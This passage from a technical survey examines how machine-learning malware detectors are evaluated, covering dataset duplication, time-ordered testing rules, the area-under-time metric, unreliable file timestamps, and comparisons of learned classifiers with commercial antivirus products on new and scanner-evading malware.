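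Removing files with identical hashes doesn't stop near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined collections of programs converted into pictures, usually by drawing each byte as a shade of grey. One collection, MaleX, has about a million Windows programs, all with different hashes. After a random split, 40.5% of the test pictures had an identical or nearly identical picture in the training set. Larson and Leach removed such near-copies from seven smaller collections and retrained their models. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the collections and did not change significantly on the other two.

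Part of the duplication comes from representing programs as pictures. In one collection of Windows malware, 19.7% of the pictures had a near-copy, compared with 2.2% of the same programs' static feature vectors, and removing near-copies from the vectors did not reduce accuracy. Most of the collections also test whether a model can name a malware family, which is a different task from detection. So near-copies are a serious problem for picture-based models and perhaps a minor one for decision trees on EMBER features. The trees can still benefit from training on earlier or later members of a test program's family, even if those aren't near-copies.

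### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues set out three rules for a realistic test, along with free software, also called TESSERACT, that applies them:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The malware and the goodware in each test period must come from that same period.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the wild.

They developed the rules on Android apps because the public archive AndroZoo holds millions of apps with dates. Their main example is DREBIN, a 2014 classifier. It records yes-or-no facts about an app, such as which permissions it requests and which system functions it calls, gives each fact a weight, and adds up the weights.

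In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives DREBIN's F1 score on both datasets. In both, malware makes up 10% of the training apps and 10% of the test apps.

| Test design | Apps from 2014–2016 | Apps from 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Some test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.64 |
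| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.47 |

On the larger dataset, following the rules reduces DREBIN's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.47. Part of this drop is due to ageing rather than bad methodology, because the realistic test trains DREBIN on apps from 2014 and then runs it unchanged for four years, until the end of 2018. In the first three months after training, its average F1 was 0.75, about 0.10 below the cross-validation score. The rest of the drop came later. The realistic score on the smaller dataset may be higher because testing covers only two years.

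The second rule guards against a model that learns to tell time periods apart. If all the malware is from 2014 and all the goodware is from 2016, any app that uses a function Android introduced in 2015 must be goodware. Breaking the rule raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77 on the smaller dataset but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger one, probably because the features that separated the periods in training indicated the wrong class in the test.

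The third rule matters because precision, and therefore F1, rises with the share of malware in the test set. Kan and colleagues tested this with a version of DREBIN trained on data that was 90% malware. In a time-ordered test, its F1 was 0.39 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.80 when malware made up 90%.

Nobody knows exactly what share of test files should be malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. For Windows programs, Kan and colleagues found too little evidence to choose a figure and kept the proportions of an existing dataset. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), a plan for an experiment on EMBER2024, proposes trying a range of shares, including one malicious file for every 55 benign ones, which is close to the proportion reported for company computers. Researchers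 can also avoid the problem by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, because neither rate depends on the share of malware.

### Area under time

A classifier that researchers test month by month gets a list of scores, and comparing two such lists is awkward. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a single number, the area under time (AUT). If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the scores in *N* successive test periods, then

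AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁) / 2, summing over *k* = 1, …, *N* − 1.

The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. This gives the area under the line that joins the scores on a graph, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1.

Suppose a classifier has monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.75. A classifier with the same scores in reverse order also has an AUT of 0.75, as does one that scores 0.75 every month, even though only the first urgently needs retraining.

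A single AUT for a long period can hide differences between classifiers within that period. Kan and colleagues found this when they compared DREBIN with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Over 48 months the two had almost identical AUTs, 0.50 and 0.49, but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year, by 0.55 to 0.51, and behind in the third, by 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers recommend also calculating AUT over shorter windows, which shows some of these differences.

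AUT also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, because each belongs to only one pair of adjacent periods. The first month after training best reflects how a newly trained classifier handles new malware, so that month's score is a more direct measure of day-one detection than AUT.

### Good rules, different answers

A test can follow all three of TESSERACT's rules and still give misleading results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both follow the rules, and they overlap from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained five classifiers on one year at a time and tested each on the next year. All five had a higher average AUT on APIGraph than on Transcendent. DREBIN, for example, averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. They identified five factors that can cause such differences: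 the type of date used, the choice of training year, the app stores, the number of detections required to label an app malicious, and the size of the dataset.

Changing only the training year can reverse a ranking of classifiers. The table shows AUT on Transcendent for DREBIN and MalScan, a classifier that represents each app as a graph.

| Training year | Test year | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
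| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

DREBIN was well ahead of MalScan in every year except 2018, so a test on 2018 alone would put MalScan slightly ahead. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They recommend repeating the test with several training years and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUTs, which are 0.72 and 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan.

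A classifier can use an Android app's store as a shortcut for telling malware from goodware, much as it can use packers and compilers on Windows. Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware is from Google Play, while about 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, a malware archive. To test the effect of such a mismatch, Chow and colleagues built datasets in which the goodware came from Google Play and the malware from other sources, or the other way round. DREBIN's F1 was 0.90 when the training and test data matched in this respect. It fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test data, because the classifier had mostly learned where apps came from. Even when both classes came from the same store, a DREBIN model trained on Google Play apps had an F1 of 0.78 on Google Play apps and only 0.27 on apps from elsewhere.

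The number of detections required for a malicious label affects which malware gets into the test. APIGraph requires 15 and Transcendent requires four. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a requirement of two, the AUT of their best classifier fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and over the last 18 months it fell to 0.68. Changing the requirement had no clear effect on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues recommend two, the lowest number that earlier research found to give stable labels.

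Requiring many scanners to flag a file before counting it as malware is a particularly bad choice for studying what scanners miss, because it leaves out the malware they find hardest to detect. Kan and colleagues' Windows experiment used a dataset that required at least 40 detections. A good score on such data is good evidence that a classifier can recognise malware that most scanners eventually detect, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise malware that most of them never catch.

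Small datasets can distort AUT, partly because it counts every month equally. Transcendent has only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving that month out raised one classifier's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. Chow and colleagues calculated that a representative dataset for Google Play from 2021 to 2023 needs about 196,000 apps if 10% of them are malware. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.43 on such datasets and 0.59 on smaller ones in which 42% of the apps were malware, which again shows the effect of breaking the third rule.

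Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 violated at least three of the five recommendations the researchers made. Only seven datasets had been tested with more than one split between training and test periods.

### Unreliable dates

Every time-ordered test depends on the dates of the files, and an Android app has several. The date inside the app's code file is supposed to show when the app was built, but attackers can easily change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Other dates record when the app reached Google Play, AndroZoo or VirusTotal.

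Chow and colleagues compared these dates for 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. They measured how closely the monthly pattern of arrivals at each service matched that of publication, on a scale where 1 means identical. VirusTotal's first-seen dates scored between 0.13 and 0.23, so they are a poor guide to when an app was published. They recommend using a store's own publication dates, but most Windows programs have no central store to provide them.

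A Windows program's header includes a compile timestamp, which should record when the compiler produced the program. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this timestamp with the first-seen date for 2.9 million Windows programs from EMBER2024. The median gap was 204 days for benign files and 3,157 days, or more than eight and a half years, for malicious ones. In both classes, the timestamp made one file in twenty appear at least 54 years old, far older than Windows. This is probably because many files have a zero in this field, which stands for 1 January 1970.

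Malware authors falsify timestamps to hide when they were working or to make a file blend in with the files around it. Some benign software also has wrong timestamps. Some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed value so that compiling the same code twice produces identical files. Others compile on a virtual machine whose clock returns to an old date whenever they restore the machine.

Bad compile timestamps were somewhat more common in malicious files than in benign ones, though Raff and Kapoor describe the problem as about equally common in both classes. They called a timestamp "obviously bad" if it was zero, earlier than 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after the first-seen date, or shared by at least 1,000 files. By that rule, 48% of malicious test files had a bad timestamp, against 33% of benign ones. But benign files were more likely to have a timestamp later than their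 first-seen date (about 13%, compared with 7% of malicious files). Ordering either class by compile timestamp would therefore put many files in the wrong period.

The timestamp is also one of the 2,568 numbers in the standard EMBER features. Because the typical gap is much longer for malware, a classifier could use a recent compile date as a sign that a file is benign. An attacker can change that date without affecting how the program runs.

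Raff and Kapoor tried to estimate a file's first-seen date from the file itself, which would help researchers who lack access to VirusTotal. They tested decision trees and a neural network that reads raw bytes. The best direct predictions were off by a median of 163 days, although the test files all appeared within about twelve weeks of one another. Nearly every test file was newer than the training files, but the tree model dated fewer than one in ten of them after the training period. Apparently it had learned the range of dates in its training data but little about what makes a program recent.

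The models could not even put files in the right order. Raff and Kapoor measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation. The best result in any test was 0.22, on a set of only 605 files, and sorting those files by compile timestamp did almost as well. On the main test set, the best result was 0.10, and it came from the raw timestamp.

The models were much better at the easier task of predicting whether a timestamp was trustworthy. Without using the timestamp field itself, the decision trees predicted whether the timestamp was within 30 days of the first-seen date with an AUC of 0.97. Researchers could use such a model to discard files with doubtful dates. However, only 22% of the test files had a timestamp that close to their first-seen date, and those files might not represent the rest.

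For Windows, the first-seen date is therefore the best available choice, but it shows only that a file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of files that existed for months or years without reaching any public service. Some of the "new" malware in a test is therefore old malware that somebody uploaded late. A vendor may already have a signature for it, and the classifier may have trained on its relatives. The scanner's day-one detection rate and the classifier's rate can then both overstate how well they detect malware that is really new, and the measured difference between them could be too large or too small.

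## Classifiers and scanners compared on the same new files

In tests on the same new files, classifiers have beaten plain signatures by a wide margin but finished commercial products only slightly or not at all. The tests span about twenty years and differ in the files used, the false alarm rate allowed and, most importantly, what researchers used as the scanner.

### A scanner built for the experiment

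Schultz, Eskin and colleagues reported the first large advantage for a classifier in 2001, in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*. Their classifier caught more than twice as much new malware as a signature-based scanner. They downloaded 3,265 malicious programs from public file servers and collected 1,001 benign ones, mostly from a fresh installation of Windows 98 and Office 97. They labelled the programs with an up-to-date McAfee scanner.

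Schultz and colleagues wrote their own signature scanner for the comparison instead of using a commercial one. They assumed that McAfee's scanner already had a signature for every malicious file in the collection, so testing it could not show how well a scanner detects unknown malware. For each malicious training file, their scanner found the byte sequences that occurred in no benign training file and joined them into a signature.

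Their two most accurate classifiers used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each feature occurs in malicious and in benign training files. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities for a new file's features to see which class is more likely. One classifier used the text strings in each program. The other used byte sequences, split among six models because the full table did not fit in a gigabyte of memory.

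| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own signatures | 33.75% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes on strings | 97.43% | 3.80% |
| Six naive Bayes models on bytes | 97.76% | 6.01% |

The methods in these rows have very different false positive rates. Schultz and colleagues also reported a stricter setting, suitable for a mail server, that detected 65.62% of the malware with a false positive rate of 0.39%, or about four benign programs. This detection rate is slightly less than twice the signature scanner's, and it reduces the classifier's lead over the scanner from 64 percentage points to 32.

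The researchers shuffled the collection into five parts and tested on each in turn, so a file only had to be absent from training to count as "new". This is probably why such specific signatures matched a third of the test malware, since many of those files must have had close variants in the training set. The same variants would have helped the classifiers.

Some of the patterns the classifiers learned also seem specific to the files in the collection. The string "windows" occurred 47 times, 45 of them in benign programs. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm that the researchers tried on a subset of 38 malicious and 206 benign programs, produced a rule that flagged any program using Microsoft's Visual Basic library. Such patterns can separate a new Office installation from a virus archive, but they would probably do worse on a computer with varied software.

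Commercial scanners in 2001 already had hand-written heuristics for catching unknown viruses. Schultz and colleagues could not include these because vendors did not publish how the heuristics were made. Their experiment therefore shows that learning generalises better than exact byte signatures, but not how much better it was than the antivirus software people were using.

### Malware discovered after training

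Kolter and Maloof (2004), in *Learning to detect malicious executables in the wild*, used short runs of consecutive bytes as features. They believed theirs was the only learned detector of malicious programs then in practical use. Their longer account, *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild* (2006), describes a collection of 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious programs, which contained more than 255 million distinct byte runs. They kept the most informative runs and tried several learning methods. Boosted decision trees, close relatives of the gradient-boosted trees that are now standard, did best, with an AUC of 0.996.

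In their 2006 work, Kolter and Maloof added a test on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had gathered the original collection. The boosted trees caught 98% of them at a target false positive rate of 5%. This is better evidence than a shuffled test that a classifier can recognise later malware, but the false positive rate is high. If 1% of 10,000 incoming files were malware, the trees would catch 98 malicious files and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Showing an advantage over commercial scanners would also require the scanners' results on the same 291 files.

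### One classifier against 32 scanners

Miller and colleagues tested a classifier, retrained weekly, on VirusTotal programs for which they also had the scanners' results. They trained the first model on files from 2012 and ran the test from January 2013 to June 2014. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. It used both static features and behaviour recorded in a sandbox.

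With the labels available at the time, the classifier detected 72% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. This detection rate was about as good as that of the best of the 32 scanners.

Some features of the test bias this result toward the classifier and others toward the scanners. VirusTotal runs scanners from the command line, so they cannot monitor a program as it runs, whereas the classifier had sandbox records. The labels favour the scanners because the scanners' verdicts helped to create them. The versions on VirusTotal also differ from the products that customers install. According to a summary by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Zhu, Shi and colleagues compared 36 products with their VirusTotal versions and found that the VirusTotal versions detected more malware on average but raised more false alarms.

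The test also mixed old files with new ones, because Miller and colleagues counted every submission of a file, including repeats, to reflect how common it was. By the time a file was resubmitted, vendors might have written a signature for it and the classifier might have trained on it. The 72% detection rate therefore applies to a stream of VirusTotal submissions, and the rate for files on their first day could be lower.

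The classifier outperformed the scanners when an analyst reviewed some of the files. Each week, the system selected the files that the current model scored as most suspicious among those the scanners had passed, and sent them for review. It added files that scored above a very high threshold to the training set as malware without review. Ten reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%, still at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With 80 daily reviews but only static features, which removes the sandbox advantage, the system detected 84% and still outperformed the scanners.

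However, the researchers only simulated the analyst, by revealing the label that each file would eventually receive. A real analyst would make mistakes, so the researchers also simulated one who recognised only 90% of malicious files and wrongly labelled 5% of benign ones as malicious. Detection then fell from 89% to 82%, still well above the 72% that the system achieved without an analyst. All these runs used the same learning algorithm, so the gain of 10 to 17 points came from better labels.

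Miller and colleagues also looked separately at 6,873 malicious programs that no scanner had flagged when they were first submitted. With 80 reviews a day, their system caught 44% of these at an overall false positive rate of 1%, and 32% at 0.1%. On benign programs that no scanner had flagged at first, its false positive rates were 2.0% and 0.2%, double the overall figures, because these programs had not yet entered the training set. A false positive rate measured on a stream with many repeated files can therefore understate the rate for new files.

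### Signatures and learning at Oak Ridge

*Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest comparison of commercial signatures with commercial learning. The team, mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested four products for an organisation that was deciding what to buy. Two ran on users' computers. One used only signatures, and the other, according to its vendor, used learning and no signatures. The other two products inspected files crossing the network. One combined learning with signatures and did not run the files, while the other ran them in a sandbox and passed the results to a classifier. The vendors allowed publication only if the products stayed anonymous.

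The researchers sent 2,554 malicious and 982 benign files across a test network with no internet connection. Most of the malware came from VirusShare, a public archive, so the vendors could have seen it before. To get malware the vendors could not have seen, the researchers made 403 Windows programs and kept them off any machine with internet access. They also built 199 polyglots, files valid in two formats, by combining malicious Java archives with images. Another 27 files imitated the methods of advanced attackers.

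| Files | Signatures, on computer | Learning, on computer | Learning and signatures, on network | Sandbox and learning, on network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public 32-bit Windows malware (400) | 50.5% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Public 64-bit Windows malware (400) | 23.3% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| New Windows malware made for the test (403) | 3.5% | 48.6% | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Malicious Office files (400) | 78.2% | 0% | 87.3% | 73.5% |
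| Malicious PDFs (400) | 51.2% | 0% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Polyglots (199) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All malware (2,554) | 34.2% | 33.9% | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| Benign files wrongly flagged (982) | 0% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

On the new Windows programs, each learning product detected more than ten times as much as the signature product. But the learning products also did worse on new malware. The one that runs on users' computers detected 85.5% of public 32-bit malware but only 48.6% of the new programs, which were also 32-bit. Its training data may have included the public malware, so 48.6% is the better estimate of how well it generalises to malware like the test team's.

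The test team's new malware may not resemble what real attackers produce. Berlin and Saxe had rejected home-made samples as a testing method, partly because they would differ from malware in circulation. New files can also contain components that a scanner already recognises. The researchers built the 27 imitation attacks with Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation toolkit that criminals also use, and disguised the output. The signature product still caught 18 of the 27, one more than the learning product on users' computers, probably because its vendor had good signatures for Cobalt Strike.

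The products also had different false positive rates. The learning product that ran on users' computers raised 29 false alarms, all among the 200 benign 32-bit programs. That is a rate of 14.5% on the type of file where it had its large lead. The signature product had no false alarms. Its vendor could presumably have caught more new malware by accepting looser matches, so the 45-point difference overstates the learning product's advantage at equal false positive rates. However, the researchers deliberately included benign utilities that earlier detection research had often misclassified, and the learning product would probably have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary software.

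Over all file types, the signature product and the learning product on users' computers each detected about 34% of the malware. They tied because the learning product detected no malicious Office files, PDFs or Java archives. Together they detected 57%. Bridges and colleagues write that all four products missed 37% of the malware, but their table of combined results implies 33%, or roughly 850 files. Almost a quarter of those were polyglots. Among the new Windows programs, the four together missed 37%.

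Bridges and colleagues thought the signature product might still be the better buy. Their cost model assumed that a network handles 125,000 files a year, that 1.16% of them are malicious, that an undetected malicious file costs up to $2,000, and that each alert takes about $70 of an analyst's time. On these assumptions, the first year would cost $2.10 million with the signature product and $2.39 million with the learning product on users' computers. About $256,000 of that difference comes from false alarms, extrapolated from the 29 misclassified files, so the conclusion depends heavily on an unusually difficult set of benign software. The learning products become cheaper if more than a couple of per cent of malicious files are novel or unusual and missing one costs far more than $2,000.

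### Freezing commercial products

Testing companies have also stopped updating whole products and then tested them on new malware. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page lists ten such "retrospective" tests between May 2009 and 2015. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2015) measured heuristics, generic signatures and behavioural protection without an internet connection. The report appeared months later because the testers had to run the malware and analyse the results.

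Newer companies that used machine learning as a selling point were harder to test. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas tried to buy Cylance's software for their *Product Comparative Test* (2016) through dealers in Italy and Austria, but neither dealer could get a licence. The testers eventually got access through a third party. They paid for the work themselves and suggested that several newer vendors were avoiding tests to keep attracting customers with unproven claims.

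AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test* (2018) later made a broader comparison. The testers froze nine business products on 14 November 2017, disconnected them from the internet and exposed them to 1,000 malicious files that appeared during the following week. According to telemetry, these files had been unknown before the freeze. In the same month, the testers also ran the products, with all protection features enabled, against about 300 live attacks, most of them malicious web addresses.

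| Product | Frozen and offline, new files | Online, live attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.9% | 100% |
| Cylance | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Kaspersky Lab | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| CrowdStrike | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Symantec | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Sophos | 89.0% | 100% |
| McAfee | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| Carbon Black | 83.3% | 91.9% |
| SentinelOne | 81.0% | 84.2% |

Cylance, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, which had built their businesses around machine learning, averaged 92.5% in the frozen test. The five long-established antivirus companies (Bitdefender, Kaspersky, Symantec, Sophos and McAfee) averaged 93.3%. The spread within each group was far larger than this difference, so a vendor's reputation for machine learning was a poor guide to how well its product handled new files.

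Bitdefender paid for the test, chose the competitors and came first. The testers corrected its results after it fixed a bug in the first version they received. They also switched on all of Bitdefender's features but left five products, including Cylance's and Kaspersky's, at their default settings. SentinelOne was at a disadvantage offline because its version needed a cloud connection for some of its default protection. A test with an independent sponsor might have ranked the products differently, but the results would have to change a lot to show that the newer companies were clearly ahead.

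Cylance had a high detection rate, but it also blocked more harmless items than some customers would want. In the online test it blocked 12 of 300 harmless cases, compared with three for Sophos. Its default policy blocked every script, and it was the only product to stop all 25 clean Microsoft scripts that the testers tried.

A week is also a short time for a model to go without updates. *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), by the British testing company SE Labs, covered a much longer period. SE Labs kept Cylance's May 2015 model offline and exposed it to malware that first appeared between 11 and 33 months later. The model stopped 43 of 45 threats. Models from October 2015, June 2016 and April 2017 gave similar results.

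Cylance sponsored this test and chose the models, while SE Labs selected the malware and did not share it with Cylance until testing was over. SE Labs' blog post *Predictably Evil* presented the work as a challenge to the "often magical claims" of newer vendors. The result is good evidence that a learned model can block some malware written years later, but the test included no rival products, so it does not show whether the model outperforms them.

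The sample was also small and narrow. The 45 threats were five variants each of nine families, including the widely reported ransomware WannaCry and NotPetya. Even if the variants were independent, detecting 43 of 45 would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 85% to 99%. All five WannaCry files first appeared 24 months after the model and all five NotPetya files 25 months after, so the number of independent observations is probably closer to nine. SE Labs recorded no false positives on 50 popular applications and 50 websites, though it did not count one quarantined spreadsheet viewer because it came with unwanted software. With only 50 applications, a false positive rate of 5% could go unnoticed.

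SE Labs summarised the result as an average "predictive advantage" of 25 months, the time between the model's creation and a threat's first appearance. This figure depends largely on which threats the testers chose. If a model blocks nearly everything, its score is the average age gap between the model and the test files, so choosing later malware would raise it.

### Why the margin depends on the opponent

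The four comparisons with a usable baseline fall into two groups.

| Comparison | Scanner | Classifier or learning-based product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues, strict setting | 33.8% (researchers' own signatures) | 65.6% | 32 points |
| Bridges and colleagues, new Windows programs | 3.5% (signature-only product) | 48.6% | 45 points |
| Miller and colleagues, without an analyst | About 72% (best scanners on VirusTotal) | 72% | About 0 |
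| AV-Comparatives, frozen products | 99.9% (Bitdefender) | 99.5% (Cylance) | −0.4 points |

The first two rows compare classifiers with signature matching, which could only detect patterns from known malware. The last two compare them with the best of several commercial products, which had other ways to detect new files. This difference matters more than the date of the test. The Oak Ridge test came nearly twenty years after the one by Schultz and colleagues, and classifiers still beat signatures by a huge margin.

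The 32-point advantage in 2001 and the near-tie in 2018 therefore measure different things, and the difference between them does not show a decline. Nobody repeated the same test on products from successive years. The advantage over actual antivirus products in 2001 is unknown, and the products' heuristics may well have made it smaller than 32 points.

Some of the classifiers' advantage probably disappeared as vendors adopted the same methods. IBM had added a statistical method for extracting signatures to its antivirus software before 2001, but Kolter and Maloof knew of no other learned detector in the field in 2004. In 2016 Berlin and Saxe described a typical product's static engine as using signatures, machine learning or both. Sophos, an antivirus company since the 1980s, had a deep-learning module in the 2018 test. Bridges and colleagues call machine learning a "current mainstay" of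 commercial detectors. When commercial scanners also use machine learning, a laboratory classifier can outperform them only through better data, better features or a greater tolerance for false alarms, and large vendors usually have more data.

A classifier trained on scanner verdicts can also learn the scanners' mistakes. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, most of the training labels came from the combined verdicts of 32 vendors. The classifier could generalise from those labels to new files, but where the vendors had wrongly passed a whole type of malware, it learned to do the same. This helps to explain why it only matched the best vendors until the simulated analyst corrected some of its labels.

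Products also have defences that a file classifier lacks. Sophos stopped 89.0% of new files when frozen and offline, but 100% of live attacks when it had cloud services, web filtering and its other features. The two tests used different attacks, so the 11-point difference is only suggestive. It indicates that a classifier can beat one component of a product yet add little to the protection a customer already has.

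Published scores for whole products are often so high that a learned classifier could barely improve on them. In an updated version of their paper, Bridges and colleagues note that the testing company AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 business products full marks for protection in April 2022 and put the industry's average detection of new malware at 99.8%. They suspect that such tests are too easy, since none of the four products they tested detected even 60% of the malware. But their test had no cloud access and included many unusual files, so not all of its extra difficulty reflects ordinary use. If products do stop 99.8% of the new malware in a test, even a perfect classifier could lead by only 0.2 percentage points, and any larger benefit would have to come from malware that such tests leave out.

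## Files that every scanner missed at first

High scores for whole products don't measure how much a classifier helps detect malware that no product recognises in time. EMBER2024 is the first public malware benchmark with a separate collection of such files, which Joyce and colleagues call the challenge set. Their classifier does much worse on these files than on ordinary new malware, though the published scores exaggerate the difference.

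### Building the challenge set

For files first submitted between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024, Joyce and colleagues saved VirusTotal's verdicts from the first 24 hours as well as the later verdicts they used to label the files. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated scanners eventually flagged it. Scanners count as related if, for example, one licenses the other's engine or the two vendors share data. They labelled a file benign if no scanner flagged it in a rescan at least 30 days after submission, and discarded files that met neither condition.

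The ordinary part of the benchmark has 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious. The first 52 weeks form the training set (2,626,000 files), and the last 12 form the test set (606,000 files). Joyce and colleagues dropped any file that was a near-copy of one they had already chosen from the same week.

The challenge set holds 6,315 malicious files that no scanner flagged at first and at least five unrelated scanners flagged later. Most are Windows programs (4,868), and the rest are PDFs, Linux programs and Android apps. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the ordinary training and test sets.

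Malware that gets past all 70 or so scanners is rare. Raff and Kapoor counted 605 Windows challenge files from after the training year, while the ordinary test set has 270,000 malicious Windows files from the same period, a ratio of about one to 450. The true proportion may be lower, because Joyce and colleagues capped the number of ordinary files per week but made the challenge set as large as they could. Any single scanner misses far more malware, since one detection by any product kept a file out of the challenge set.

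### Why the scores fall so far

Joyce and colleagues tested their decision trees on three groups of malware: the ordinary test files, the 2,709 files from families absent from the training year, and the challenge set. They combined each group with the same 303,000 benign files. They reported PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows the precision at each detection rate as the threshold is lowered. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that assigns scores at random would score the share of malware in the test, which is 0.5 for the ordinary test and 0.02 for the challenge test.

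Even a good classifier's precision depends on the share of malware in the test. If the classifier detected 94.48% of the malware in every test at a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would be 99% on the ordinary test, 66% on the challenge test and 46% on the new families.

A rough calculation shows how much of each drop in PR AUC comes from the share of malware. Assume that, on a suitable scale, the scores of benign and malicious files form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

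detection rate at 1% FPR = Φ(*d* − 2.33),

ROC AUC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and ROC AUC is the full name of the AUC in Canale's experiments. Setting *d* to 3.92 gives a detection rate of 94.5%, a ROC AUC of 0.997 and a PR AUC of 0.997 on the ordinary test, all close to the reported values. The last column of the table keeps *d* the same and changes only the share of malware.

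| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of malware | Reported PR AUC | Expected if equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9971 | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.8992 | about 0.91 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.5722 | about 0.94 |

The smaller share of malware could explain nearly all of the drop in score for new families. Joyce and colleagues concluded that performance "clearly degrades" on novel families, but their figures are weak evidence of that. A modest decline is still possible. They report the ordinary ROC AUC as 0.9969 in one place and 0.9949 in another, and curves fitted to the lower figure raise the expected score for new families to about 0.93.

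The score is far lower on the challenge test than on the new-family test, even though malware makes up more than twice as large a share of the challenge test, which should raise the score. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the share of malware, also fell, from 0.9969 on the ordinary test to 0.9542 on the challenge test. Those values mean that a random benign file scores higher than a random malicious one about 5% of the time on the challenge test, up from 0.3%.

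### Comparing file formats

Joyce and colleagues also trained a classifier for each file format and tested it on challenge files of that format. The classifiers for Android apps and 64-bit Windows programs had the lowest PR AUCs, and the researchers described malware in both formats as particularly difficult to detect. But the share of malware varies from 1% to 12% across these tests, and PR AUC depends on that share.

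| Format | Challenge files | Share of malware | PR AUC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .NET (Windows) | 829 | 2.7% | 0.8539 | 0.9865 |
| PDF | 805 | 11.8% | 0.7841 | 0.9066 |
| 32-bit Windows | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.6646 | 0.9689 |
| Linux | 386 | 11.4% | 0.6008 | 0.9311 |
| 64-bit Windows | 814 | 1.3% | 0.4651 | 0.9503 |
| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.2374 | 0.9101 |

(Joyce and colleagues list 805 .NET files, the same number as for PDFs, but their own total and Raff and Kapoor's count of Windows files both imply 829.)

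.NET programs rank first by both PR AUC and ROC AUC. PDFs rank second by PR AUC but last by ROC AUC. Their ROC AUC is almost the same as that of Android apps, but their PR AUC is more than three times as high, probably largely because malware makes up eleven times as large a share of the PDF test set.

The Android-only classifier's PR AUC of 0.2374 is doubtful for another reason. On the same malicious and benign apps, the classifier trained on all six formats had a PR AUC of 0.7644, even though its ROC AUC was lower, at 0.8700. The low score may therefore be due more to the Android-only classifier than to the apps. Both PR AUCs are also imprecise because the test included only 256 malicious apps.

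### How many missed files the classifier catches

The most useful figure for somebody deciding whether to run a classifier alongside a scanner would be the detection rate on the challenge set at a fixed false positive rate. Joyce and colleagues give this rate only for the ordinary test, and no later paper appears to give it for the challenge set. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone cite the benchmark's 94.48% in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), but run their own experiments on older collections.

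The bell-curve calculation converts a ROC AUC of 0.9542 to a *d* of 2.39, which gives a rough estimate of 52% for the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The same curves predict a PR AUC of 0.54 on the challenge test, not far from the reported 0.5722. Without assuming a shape for the curves, we can conclude only that the detection rate lies between about 13% and 96%, based on the two published scores.

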